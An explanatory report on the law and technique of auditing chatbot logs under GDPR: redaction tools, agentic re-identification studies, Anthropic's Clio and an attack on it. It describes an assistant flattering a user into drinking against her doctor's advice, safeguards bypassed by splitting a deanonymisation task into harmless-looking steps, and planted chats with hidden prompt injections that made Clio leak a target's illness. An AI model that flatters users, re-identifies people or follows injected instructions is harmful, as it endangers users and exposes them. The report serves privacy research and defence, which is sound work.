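| Article 9 exemption | Needed for users and the people they mention | Needed, unless the text is anonymous for the auditor; the company needs one to redact | Needed for the analysis behind the counts |
| Telling users | Required, including who receives the text | Required, even if the auditor can identify nobody | Required for the analysis |
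| Impact assessment | Needed | Needed in most cases | Sensible for the analysis |
| Sending it outside Europe | Needs transfer safeguards | Best treated as a transfer | Unrestricted |

If the auditor receives counts instead of raw text, most of the legal work remains but shifts to the company, which already holds the chats. The auditor then cannot read the evidence. In a mixed design, the company releases counts for all 10,000 conversations, and the auditor reads a redacted random sample of 300 on the company's premises. The auditor still needs an Article 9 exemption for those 300, probably the one for research, which a university is more likely to have than a commercial auditing firm.

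### Whether privacy law blocks scrutiny

Some critics see privacy law as an obstacle to holding AI companies to account. A company can have contractors read private chats, as processors, to improve its product, as with the contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies. An independent auditor who wants to read the same chats to check on the company needs a separate legal basis and a separate exemption for the sensitive parts, though the users lose about the same amount of privacy either way. If the member states' article on AI becomes law, it will give companies more freedom to use the chats without giving outsiders any more right to see them. A company that doesn't want to be audited can also cite its users' privacy, even if that isn't its real reason.

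The other view is that the law mostly determines what form the scrutiny takes. Anthropic's pilot supports this, because the groups were free to publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic even though no outside researcher saw a conversation. The Uber drivers' access requests also show that data-protection law can help outsiders get evidence that a company might not have volunteered.

Data-protection law is a bigger obstacle to auditing rare conduct than common conduct such as flattery. For common conduct, an auditor can answer the question with counts and a small redacted sample, and even if the GDPR were repealed, the company could still refuse to share transcripts. Confirming rare conduct means reviewing thousands of flagged and unusually sensitive chats. Because Article 9 of the GDPR has no exemption for audits, the law can prevent an independent check of the company's own count.

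## Removing personal details from transcripts

Redaction removes personal details from transcripts so that an auditor can read a sample without learning who the users are. It works fairly well on names and email addresses but much worse on other facts that make a person recognisable. An auditor often needs those facts to judge the assistant's reply.

### How redaction works

The simplest method is pattern matching. A program looks for text with a fixed format, such as an email address or a sixteen-digit card number, and replaces it. This is fast and predictable, but it misses phone numbers written out in words, and it can't reliably find names because they have no fixed format.

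Name recognition uses a model trained to label the people, places and organisations in a sentence. Microsoft's free tool Presidio, which curators of several public chat collections have used, combines name recognition with pattern matching.

Language models can also rewrite a passage to make its details less specific, changing "a cardiologist in Tromsø" to "a doctor in northern Europe". In more thorough systems, one model call guesses facts about the writer, another rewrites the text that revealed them, and the two steps repeat until the guesses fail.

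The choice of replacement also affects how well an auditor can follow a conversation and how well personal details stay hidden. In OpenAI's published example for its redaction tool, Maya Chen writes to Jordan, and both names become the same label. In a conversation about a family quarrel, the auditor could then no longer tell who had said what. Numbered labels would fix this. Mollaeefar and colleagues instead replaced each detail with a code computed from it, so a phone number got the same code wherever it appeared. Such codes need a secret key, because otherwise anyone who knows the method can compute the code for every possible phone number and look for a match.

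The company also has to redact the whole log, since an assistant that drafts a letter will repeat the sender's name and address, and a calendar search can return the names of everyone at a meeting.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a redaction model that anyone can download. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so the raw text never has to leave the machine that holds it. The model card (OpenAI, 2026) describes two steps. The model first estimates how likely each token is to belong to each of eight categories: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. A second step picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, which makes the model less likely to mask only part of an address. Users can adjust this step to mask more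 or less text.

None of the eight categories covers illnesses, jobs or employers. This is partly deliberate, because OpenAI wanted the model to keep context that isn't strongly tied to one person.

On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six European languages, Privacy Filter detected 98% of personal details, and 94% of the tokens it masked needed masking. On a synthetic set of medical consultations and legal questions, those figures fell to 79.5% and 41%. Some of that drop comes from the dataset, which counts only the questioner's own details as personal and contains unusual account numbers. After OpenAI trained the model further on a tenth of the dataset's training examples, both figures rose to 96%.

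OpenAI also ran stress tests on short English texts, some of which contained a clue such as "my home landline number". These were the detection rates:

| Detail | No clue | Clue before the detail | Clue after the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 88.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| Phone number | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| Identifying date | 22.0% | 89.4% | 49.6% |
| Address | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |

According to the model card, the filter can miss uncommon names, names that follow regional conventions, initials and new kinds of passwords or keys, and it may do worse in languages other than English. In one test, the user said that "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number much later. The filter missed more of these numbers as the gap grew. Real users do refer back to things they said dozens of messages earlier, though they rarely use code words.

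Even a low error rate can leave personal details in many conversations. Suppose each conversation contains ten personal details and the filter misses each one independently. About 18% of conversations would keep at least one detail at a detection rate of 98% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and about 90% would at a rate of 79.5%. Misses probably cluster in practice, so fewer conversations would be affected, but OpenAI describes Privacy Filter as "not an anonymization tool".

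### One message in three versions

Suppose a user writes this message:

> I'm Marta Lindqvist, I'm 58, and I've run the harbour museum in Skarvik since my husband Per died. Last spring we raised a grain ship that sank in the 1740s, and next month I'm giving a talk about it at the maritime archaeology congress in Gdańsk. My rheumatologist has put me on methotrexate and told me not to drink at all, but there's a reception on the first night. One glass of wine will be fine, won't it?

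The assistant replies that one glass won't hurt and that she has earned it. After name recognition, the message looks like this:

> I'm NAME, I'm 58, and I've run the harbour museum in PLACE since my husband NAME died. Last spring we raised a grain ship that sank in the 1740s, and next month I'm giving a talk about it at the maritime archaeology congress in PLACE. My rheumatologist has put me on methotrexate and told me not to drink at all, but there's a reception on the first night. One glass of wine will be fine, won't it?

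A transcript's writer can be easy to identify even after software has masked every name. Suppose a user mentions that she is 58, runs a harbour museum, takes a particular drug, and is giving a congress talk about a grain ship the museum raised last spring. Thousands of people are 58, and many run museums, but the combination of details points to one person. Congresses publish their programmes, and probably only one talk is about that ship, so a reader can find her name and link it to the drug she takes.

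A language model could rewrite the message with the question of the audit in mind:

> I'm in my fifties and I work at a museum. Next month I'm giving a talk at a conference. My rheumatologist has put me on methotrexate and told me not to drink at all, but there's a reception on the first night. One glass of wine will be fine, won't it?

This version protects her much better, and the auditor can still see that the assistant told her what she wanted to hear, against her doctor's instructions. But the auditor couldn't use it to check whether the assistant had overpraised her talk. A more cautious rewrite that also removed the drug and the doctor would leave only someone asking whether she could have a glass of wine at a party, and the assistant's reply would look harmless.

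### How much people disclose

Marta's message is invented, but real ones contain similar details. *Trust No Bot*, an early study by Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, one per IP address. WildChat's curators had already cleaned the text with Presidio, but a second detector, from Microsoft's Azure service, still found personal details in over 70% of users' queries.

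That figure overstates the danger, because many of the details were names, some of which belonged to characters in stories. The detector also mistook snippets of code for web addresses. But when the researchers checked the rarer categories by hand, such as email and street addresses, almost all the labels were correct, including one for a passport number, and many of the details belonged to real people.

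They also used GPT-4 to find sensitive topics. Almost 15% of queries touched on topics, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that the detector's categories didn't cover. People also disclosed personal details while asking for something else. The detector flagged 48% of translation requests, perhaps because people paste in whole letters and emails.

Mollaeefar and colleagues found a far lower rate in publicly shared chats, about 8%, but they asked a narrower question. Their software matched patterns, then a language model decided whether the user had disclosed something private, excluding public figures and well-known places. They also excluded religion, political opinion and sexual orientation, because people usually reveal these indirectly. The pipeline agreed with expert annotators 77.5% of the time. The researchers regard the 8% as a lower bound because people had chosen to share these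 chats.

In their data, conversations longer than 15,000 characters were 2.5 times as likely to carry a privacy risk as short ones, and 60% of the disclosures in long conversations came in the last quarter. Long conversations therefore need the most care, but auditors looking for dependence or gradual flattery have to read them to the end.

### What a model can infer from cleaned text

Transcripts can still reveal personal details after users' descriptions of themselves are removed. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with their age, gender and country. A language model, Llama 3.3, removed every message in which users described themselves, for example with the phrase "as a single mother", and then guessed each user's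 details from the remaining messages.

They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its positive guesses that are correct. Always guessing the most common answer gives a baseline score.

| Guess | Model's F1 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

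The country result is less alarming than it looks, because most Brazilians presumably wrote in Portuguese, which reveals their country even after redaction. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names before the test, so some guesses may have relied on them. The model guessed gender correctly about 76% of the time, but 66% of the users were men, so always answering "male" would have been nearly as accurate.

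Many of the guesses rested on stereotypes. The model misidentified half of the women as men, often because they asked technical questions, and it did not recognize any of the 59 users aged 45 or over as being in that age group. An auditor who used a model to fill in missing ages or genders in redacted logs would bring these errors into the audit. An audit of whether the assistant treats older users worse would then put most of those users in the wrong age group.

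Guessing that someone is a Nigerian man in his twenties is also not nearly enough to identify him. Models that can search the web pose a more serious threat.

### Agents that look people up

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had held with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tested whether the scientists in 125 of these interviews could be identified. A model picked out 24 interviews that mentioned published work, and an AI agent with web search looked for the publications. It found the right ones for six interviews, which is a quarter of those it tried and about 5% of all the interviews with scientists. In some cases the publication was a thesis, which has only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li got round the models'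 safeguards by splitting the work into steps that looked harmless, such as finding a paper that matches a description.

When Li reported this, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Users whose conversations are sampled for an audit have usually not agreed to such a release.

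In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up to checking, but nobody could confirm them because the true identities weren't available. To test identification on people whose identities they knew, they took 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages, and had a model write an invented interview with each. They then removed the names and asked 15 configurations of AI models to identify the people, blocking search results from the original Reddit forum.

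The best configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Without web access, three models did so in 15% to 28%, using what they had learned in training. Confidence ratings made the attack more practical, because an attacker could run thousands of transcripts and keep only the high-confidence answers. For the six strongest configurations with web search, those answers were right 89% to 97% of the time.

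Wen and Li tested defences on 143 interviews whose participants had been identified by at least one of 12 configurations. Masking names with Presidio lowered the average identification rate from 75% to 62%, but 85% of the people were still identified by at least one configuration. Replacing true details with false ones lowered the average to 34%, though some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

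These rates don't apply to ordinary chatbot users. The 822 people had all put a good deal about themselves online, and an interviewer who asks about someone's work draws out details that can identify them. A request for a pasta recipe reveals no such details. But people also paste CVs and unpublished drafts into chats, which is a risk interviews don't have. A company can measure the risk by running the same attack on a sample of its redacted logs, on its own systems. This amounts to the regulator's motivated intruder test, with the intruder given an AI agent.

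### Privacy against usefulness

Stronger redaction removes more of what a researcher wants to know. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured this on 53 of Anthropic's interviews in which an agent had already identified the interviewee or narrowed the search to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. They redacted the interviews in several ways and had three AI models try to identify the interviewees again. They measured usefulness by counting how many links between a fact about the person and something the person had said could still be recovered from the text.

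| Method | Interviews still identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier guess-and-rewrite loop | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, most noise | 0 | 0% |
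| Random word replacement, least noise | 4–10 | 59.3% |

AURA first uses a web-search agent to find the details in an interview that could identify the person. It then masks those passages, writes several replacements for each, and chooses the one that reveals the least, breaking ties by usefulness. Because AURA targets identifying details, it protects people better than the older loop while keeping more of the content.

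When AURA masked a fixed list of attributes, it kept 95% to 97% of the facts about what people had said but only 72% to 75% of the facts about who they were. That tradeoff suits many studies of opinion, but it is less suited to an audit, because whether a reply was appropriate often depends on who was asking.

Even the best result leaves up to seven people identifiable. All 53 were hard cases, so the share in a random sample would be much lower. But a newer model may identify people whom these three missed, and a company can't redact transcripts again after releasing them.

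### Project Lily

Project Lily, OpenAI's internal name for a review of ChatGPT conversations by contractors, is the nearest thing to a large human audit of redacted logs. 404 Media revealed the review in September 2026. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked internal documents and on prompts the site had seen. One aim is to make the model less sycophantic, so the contractors' task closely resembles an audit of flattery.

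OpenAI said it uses a Privacy Filter model to try to remove personal information before the text reaches reviewers. It acknowledged that sensitive details can get through, and the prompts 404 Media saw included such details. Reviewers can read whole conversations. Constantin reports that they may also see a summary of ChatGPT's memories above a prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for before. This summary makes redaction much harder because it puts facts from many separate conversations in one place. If one chat mentions a harbour museum and another mentions methotrexate, a reviewer would learn little about Marta from either alone, but the summary could connect them.

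We can't tell from the published accuracy figures how often personal details reach the reviewers. Those figures are for the version of Privacy Filter that OpenAI released, but the company uses a fine-tuned version internally, which may be more accurate on chats.

One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Anthropic also confirmed that people review conversations to improve its models. According to Constantin, the company does this for users who have switched the setting on, and removes account identifiers first.

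An audit could expose far less user data than Project Lily apparently does. Auditors need a few hundred conversations rather than a steady stream, and they rarely need the memory summary. If the assistant's reply relied on a memory, the company can show them only that memory.

### What redaction costs the audit

OpenAI's model card warns that excess redaction can remove context needed for auditing. In the earlier example of a sixteen-year-old asking for a crash diet, masking the age would make the request look like an adult's. Place matters for legal questions, because a landlord's notice may be valid in Texas and void in Berlin. With place names masked, an auditor also couldn't see that the assistant had named the wrong place in the earlier case of the ChatGPT user who asked about an earthquake.

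These gaps can distort the results as well as weaken them. Suppose an auditor reads 300 redacted conversations, of which 27 (9%) contain a breach. A third of the breaches can't be judged because they depended on a redacted illness or age, but only 5% of the other conversations become impossible to judge. The auditor finds 18 breaches among the roughly 277 conversations that can still be judged, a rate of 6.5%. The assistant appears to behave better than it does, and a larger sample wouldn't correct this bias.

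Replacing details with broader ones preserves more information than deleting them. "Sixteen" can become "under 18", and a town can become a country. Before redacting the text, the company can also attach the facts that a rule depends on, such as the user's age group. Replacing details with plausible false ones is riskier. If the software swaps methotrexate for an antihistamine, a bad answer may look acceptable, and the auditor can't tell.

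The auditor can also measure how often redaction changes the answers. Someone who already has permission to see raw text answers the same facet for the original and redacted versions of, say, 200 conversations and reports how often the two answers differ. If they differ often, the auditor needs gentler redaction or a different way of checking the judge, such as asking the person who has read the originals.

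### Synthetic copies

Another option is to give the auditor synthetic transcripts, which a model writes to resemble the real ones. Although no user wrote the text, an invented conversation can lead to a real person if it keeps that person's details, so whether this is safer than redaction depends on what the model was shown. Wen and Li's interviews were also synthetic, and the best models still identified nearly half of the people behind them. The interviews were built for that purpose, so synthetic chat logs wouldn't necessarily expose users at the same rate. The researchers decided not to release the interviews.

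Thirty people also tried to tell the synthetic interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, about what guessing would give. An auditor therefore can't treat realism as a sign of privacy or accuracy. For example, all 822 interviews had exactly eight rounds, while real conversations can stop after one message or run to hundreds.

A company could reduce the risk by having the model work from general descriptions, such as "a user asks about alcohol while taking a prescribed drug", rather than from individual conversations. The synthetic conversations would then lack the odd details that the descriptions leave out, and unexpected failures often involve those details. Rare conduct is especially likely to disappear. If it occurs in one of every 10,000 real conversations, 10,000 synthetic ones might contain no examples or twenty, depending on the model's instructions.

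The greatest drawback of synthetic conversations is that the assistant never gave the replies in them. These replies can't prove a breach, and counting them measures the model that wrote them. Synthetic conversations are still useful for testing a facet or training human readers before they see real text. An auditor can also keep only the synthetic user's messages and have the real assistant answer them. The answers are real evidence about the assistant, but this method is still a test, with the same weaknesses that made the auditor want the logs.

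## Releasing only group results

Even a redacted transcript is about one person. A company can instead have software read the conversations and give the auditor only a description of each group of conversations and the number in it. Marta Lindqvist's question about wine and methotrexate would then be one of several hundred about alcohol and prescription drugs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have studied their users' conversations in roughly this way. How well this protects users depends on how the conversations are grouped, how large each group must be and what a model writes about the groups.

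### How Clio forms its groups

In the design Anthropic published in 2024, Clio starts with a sample of conversations, and a small, cheap model answers the facet questions for each one. For an open-ended facet, such as what the user was asking for, the model must answer in at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other proper nouns. For Marta's conversation, it might write that the user asked whether one glass of wine would be safe while taking methotrexate. This step drops the museum and the sunken ship, mostly because they have no bearing on the question.

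An embedding model then turns each answer into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get nearby vectors even if they share few words, so the vector for a question about beer and antibiotics should be close to the one for Marta's.

A standard procedure called k-means sorts the vectors into k groups. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Suppose the vectors were the single numbers 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11, and the two centres started at 1 and 2. In the first round, only the 1 goes to the first centre, and the second centre moves to 6.5, the average of the rest. In the next round, 2 and 3 are closer to the first centre, so they join the 1. The centres settle at 2 and 10.5, with 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 10 and 11 in the other.

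Every conversation goes into a group, even one that resembles nothing else in the sample. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because someone running a network of fake accounts could use those values to work out how much traffic would go unnoticed.

Clio then drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. Both minimums are necessary because one person could have fifty conversations about the same thing. According to Anthropic's 2026 appendix, the company now also merges groups that are too small on their own, so some released groups combine different activities.

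A larger model names each remaining cluster and describes it in two sentences. It works from 50 of the short answers inside the cluster and 50 of the nearest ones outside it, so the name shows what sets the cluster apart. Anthropic also tells this model to leave out private information. Another model call, the privacy auditor, rates the name and description from 1 (could identify one person or a few people) to 5 (entirely general). Clio removes clusters rated 1 or 2.

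Finally, Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, because thousands are too many to read at once. A model proposes broader headings for about 40 neighbouring clusters at a time. It then merges duplicate headings, assigns each cluster to a heading and rewrites the headings to fit the clusters under them. The number of clusters shrinks by the same factor from each level to the next. With three levels, 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or 0.1, so the middle level has about 100.

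Clio's headings become vaguer at higher levels. In one of Anthropic's examples, a WildChat user asked why their crew in a Roblox game wanted ranked matches only when the top crews were online. Clio put this conversation under advice on competitive gaming at the lowest level, but at the highest it used a heading about creating and analysing "diverse media content and entertainment", which barely describes the conversation.

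Anthropic estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, so an auditor can afford a large sample.

### How accurate the groups are

The 94% accuracy that Anthropic reported for its synthetic conversations is high, given that random guessing would have scored 5%. Accuracy was similar across 15 languages, ranging from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. But Anthropic had given Clio the 20 correct top-level categories and tested whether it could sort its own small clusters into them. When Clio had to create the categories itself, the results were sensible but less tidy. For instance, it put many questions about geopolitics in a group about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

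Anthropic's staff also checked the steps separately. They reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The cluster titles fitted 99% of the clusters of ordinary conversations and 96% of the clusters of conversations that safety software had flagged.

When the short answers were wrong, it was usually because the model had left out some of the topics in a long conversation. It tended to keep the more harmful requests, so an auditor who asked what people wanted from the assistant would slightly overestimate how harmful their requests were.

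### How private the groups are

To test privacy, Anthropic ran its auditor model at three stages of an analysis of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first model summarised them. None of the finished cluster descriptions, which are all an analyst normally sees, got a rating of 3 or below from the auditor.

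A sample of 5,000 conversations would produce only about 50 clusters, though, if each contains about 100 conversations, as Anthropic's cost estimate assumes. Finding no leaks in 50 clusters is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

The result also depends on the auditor model, which judged 98% of 1,237 test descriptions correctly. Anthropic made the bad examples by inserting fictional private information, such as names, addresses and financial details, into harmless descriptions. The test therefore shows that the auditor notices such details. It is much weaker evidence that the auditor notices combinations of ordinary facts that could identify someone, such as an age, a sex and three symptoms.

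### Finding misuse and classifier errors

Anthropic also uses Clio to find misuse. Besides the spam network, it found many accounts using the same elaborate prompt for sexual roleplay, and others reselling access to Claude. Some of these accounts had varied their text enough to evade software that looks for matching strings, but Clio still grouped them because it compares meanings.

Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations related to US politics and ran Clio on them. Staff looked into the suspicious clusters and removed some accounts, mostly for producing ordinary campaign material, which Anthropic doesn't allow.

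For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the privacy auditor, and authorised staff can open the conversations behind a cluster. An outside auditor who sees only the protected results might find a large cluster about search-engine keywords but couldn't tell whether it came from a network of fake accounts or from thousands of unrelated marketers.

Clio's check on Anthropic's safety classifiers is more useful to such an auditor. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was in a sample of 500,000, and Anthropic compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that its classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but some of the disagreements came from classifier errors. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.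 They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they had flagged only 60% of a cluster of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content.

Anthropic treated Claude's ratings as the truth for this purpose, but they can be wrong, so a disagreement only shows where either the rating or the classifier is probably wrong. An auditor could still examine a flattery classifier in the same way, by clustering the conversations it flags and looking for groups that have nothing to do with flattery. That would reveal some false alarms without anyone reading a private conversation.

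### OpenAI's fixed labels

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a large OpenAI study with a more restrictive design. The study sampled messages sent on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Software first removed personal details. Five classifiers, each a language model with a written prompt, then gave every message a label from a list fixed in advance. One classifier labeled whether a message was for paid work, and another sorted messages into asking, doing and expressing. The most detailed had 333 labels, adapted from O*NET, an American classification of work activities.

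The researchers also related usage to people's jobs and education, which is riskier because it links conversations to other information about the users. They did this in a data clean room, a controlled environment where researchers can analyse combined records without direct access to any individual's. *How People Use ChatGPT* reports no figures for groups of fewer than 100 users.

OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular publication called Signals. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* describes its figures as aggregated, released after a delay and protected with added statistical noise, among other measures. OpenAI leaves out countries with too little data.

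*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study of how such systems can leak, describes two others. Microsoft's study of health conversations with Copilot resembles Clio. Software scrubs the transcripts, a model summarises them without reproducing the user's words, and a single model then groups the summaries and names the groups. Microsoft doesn't explain how it keeps the user's words out. Google's ATLAS removes contact details, financial records, government identifiers and health information, then summarises only what it needs to assign each conversation to a category. It is unclear whether those summaries are free text or labels from a fixed list.

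### Fixed labels or free text

With fixed labels, almost nothing that Marta wrote can reach the auditor. Her message might become "health advice, not for work, asking", and no model writes a sentence that could reveal her illness or job. The labels also stay the same from month to month, so an auditor can compare figures over time, which is difficult with clusters that change on every run.

However, an auditor who uses fixed labels has to know what to look for, and would have missed calculator hacking. Free-text groups can reveal such conduct if it is common enough to form a group. In a sample of 250,000 conversations with a minimum group size of 50, conduct that occurs in fewer than 1 in 5,000 conversations can't form its own group.

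Fixed labels can also be poor descriptions. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post with the same title as the paper, points out that "asking" and "doing" overlap when someone asks how to make an email sound more professional. OpenAI checked its classifiers against human judgments on only 149 WildChat conversations, and the people often disagreed with each other, with a kappa score of 0.46 for the topic of a conversation and 0.13 for the quality of the interaction. An audit of conduct needs judgments more like those of quality, and if people can't agree on whether an exchange went well, there is little basis for calling a model's label correct.

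Labels that are harmless on their own can also identify people when combined. Two answers about work, three types of message and 333 activities make 1,998 combinations, and adding a country or a month makes more. Even in a sample of a million messages, some combinations will contain only a few people, so the minimum group size has to apply to every combination the company publishes, not just to each label.

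### Working out a withheld count

Withholding a small number doesn't help if the reader can calculate it from the others. In Anthropic's example, a cluster contains 100 conversations, and a facet sorts them by how frustrated the user was. The published result is 70% "low" and 29% "medium", with "high" withheld because the group is too small. Since every conversation falls into one of the three categories, exactly one was "high".

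The company could withhold "medium" as well, so readers would know only that the two categories total 30 conversations. It could also round to the nearest 5%. The published figures would then be 70% and 30%, and the number of highly frustrated users could be anything from zero to four. Both remedies give the auditor less precise results.

Anthropic doesn't treat a recovered count as a privacy harm in itself, because the reader learns that someone was frustrated but not who. That is reasonable for frustration, but less so if the facet covered suicidal thoughts and the reader already had a good idea who was in the cluster. Large groups can also reveal individual answers. If all 100 conversations had the same answer, that answer applies to anyone known to be in the cluster.

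Subtracting one result from another can also reveal information about one person, as in the EDPB's example of the engineers' salaries, even when every count is well above the minimum. If an auditor reran a facet on the same sample without Norwegian users and the count for one answer fell from 313 to 312, the difference would reveal a single Norwegian's answer. Anthropic considers such comparisons ineffective against its pilot because each study drew its own random sample from its own period. Users don't have that protection when an auditor keeps refining questions on one sample.

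### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing the clusters from its 2026 pilot, Anthropic had the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London try to break their privacy protections. It gave the team the clusters, two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits with an offer of more, and a written threat model describing which attackers the system must withstand and what would count as a failure.

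Anthropic listed four kinds of failure:

- linking a named person to something they discussed with Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about the members of a small, recognisable group, such as a local congregation
- linking an identifiable organisation to something it had not made public

The motivated intruder in this model knows the method in full but has no access to the system beyond what Anthropic publishes.

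The team re-identified no one, but it linked one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the tool, which many unrelated users were running. Anthropic didn't count this as a failure, since the link revealed nothing about any particular user. But text from the conversations had passed through every stage and the manual review, which is a minor case of what the system is supposed to prevent.

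Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, change how the descriptions are written so that they copy less phrasing, and test future releases itself using the team's linking method. The larger minimums will make rare conduct harder for auditors to see. If the minimum rose from 50 to 1,000 conversations, conduct would have to occur in at least 1 in 250 conversations in a sample of 250,000 to form its own cluster, compared with 1 in 5,000 before.

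Two weeks without a re-identification is decent evidence that an ordinary motivated intruder would fail to identify anyone. But the clusters are now public, so later intruders will have more time and better models.

### An attack with planted conversations

Annamalai and colleagues tested a more active attacker, who adds their own conversations to the data. Researchers have known for decades that a minimum group size is weak against this. If a group needs 50 members and 49 are fake, its description covers only one real person. The planted chats in CLIOPATRA resembled the target's so that the software would group them together. They also contained hidden instructions, known as prompt injection, that steered the models towards revealing what the target had said.

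The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio rather than Anthropic's live system. They mixed synthetic medical chats with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and tried to identify the disease mentioned in each of 100 target chats. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases (the source data contained 47). The attacker also knew which models the system used and the minimum group size, and could read the published clusters. A model that guessed from the same personal facts, without seeing any clusters, was right 22% of the time.

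The results varied greatly depending on which models ran the copy of Clio. The attacker guessed when no cluster contained the disease in one version of the attack, but gave no answer in those cases in a more cautious version.

| Models running Clio | Planted chats grouped with the target | Correct, guessing when necessary | Cautious attacker answered | Cautious answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
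| Qwen | 89% | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 46% | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 52% | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure, diseases extracted from up to 65% of chats, was measured with Qwen. With Claude, which Clio runs on and for which Anthropic wrote the prompts, the figure was 17%. For the other 83 chats, the attacker was only guessing and was right about as often as the guessing model would have been. Using a language model to interpret the clusters raised the success rate with Claude from 34% to 39%.

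The result is still bad for Clio because the attacker knew which answers to trust. Someone who can identify 17 people's illnesses with near certainty can do more harm than someone who has 34 correct answers mixed in with 66 wrong ones.

The attack succeeded less often as the number of chats grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure is two people out of 100, so the true share could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few definite exposures are a serious breach, which is clearly true for the people exposed.

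### Why the privacy check failed

Across the four model families, the attack extracted a disease from 163 clusters without any attempt to disguise it. The privacy auditor rated none of the 163 as a violation and gave more than half of them a 5, the best possible score. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better. The auditor's explanations for its ratings cited the absence of names and places and described age and gender as common information.

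This is consistent with the 98% that Anthropic measured, since the auditor was checking for the kind of detail it had been tested on. Anthropic's instructions to the auditor give a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts as an example of a 5. That score would be wrong if the description covered one person instead of hundreds, but the auditor can't check how many real people are behind the text because it is given only the text.

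The first stage also let through more personal information than its instructions suggest. With Claude, 49% of the short answers still contained the disease and 22% the age. One could object that Anthropic had told the model to remove details such as names and addresses, not illnesses, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic had made a broader claim to protect privacy. They also tried the attack on coding chats containing secret access keys, which clearly don't belong in a published cluster, and recovered the key from 56 of 100. However, those chats included a request for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably made the summary more likely to include it.

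A human reviewer would probably notice a cluster that describes one patient's age, gender and illness. The researchers therefore built a second version of the attack, in which the leaked disease appears inside a description of something unrelated and harmless. With Claude models, this version worked almost as often as the undisguised one. They didn't test the disguised version on human reviewers.

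### Whether anyone could do it in practice

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring defences such as better filtering of sensitive content and tighter access to Clio. In its threat model, Anthropic accepts that an attacker could plant conversations but considers this far too difficult for what the attacker would gain. The attacker would not know the sampling period in advance or what question the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to survive random sampling, form a tight enough group and pass automated and human review.

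Sampling is the largest of these obstacles. Suppose a study draws 250,000 conversations from 500 million, or 1 in 2,000. An attacker would need to send 100,000 planted chats to get about 50 into the sample. The target's own chat would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being sampled. If the attack worked 2% of the time when that chat was in the sample, the overall chance of exposing the target would be about 1 in 100,000.

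Narrow studies are more vulnerable to this kind of attack. If an auditor sampled 250,000 conversations about mental health and only a million existed for the period, the attacker would need to plant about 200 chats, and the target would have a 25% chance of being in the sample. Audits of sensitive or uncommon conduct tend to be narrow, so an argument about a company's whole traffic may not apply to them.

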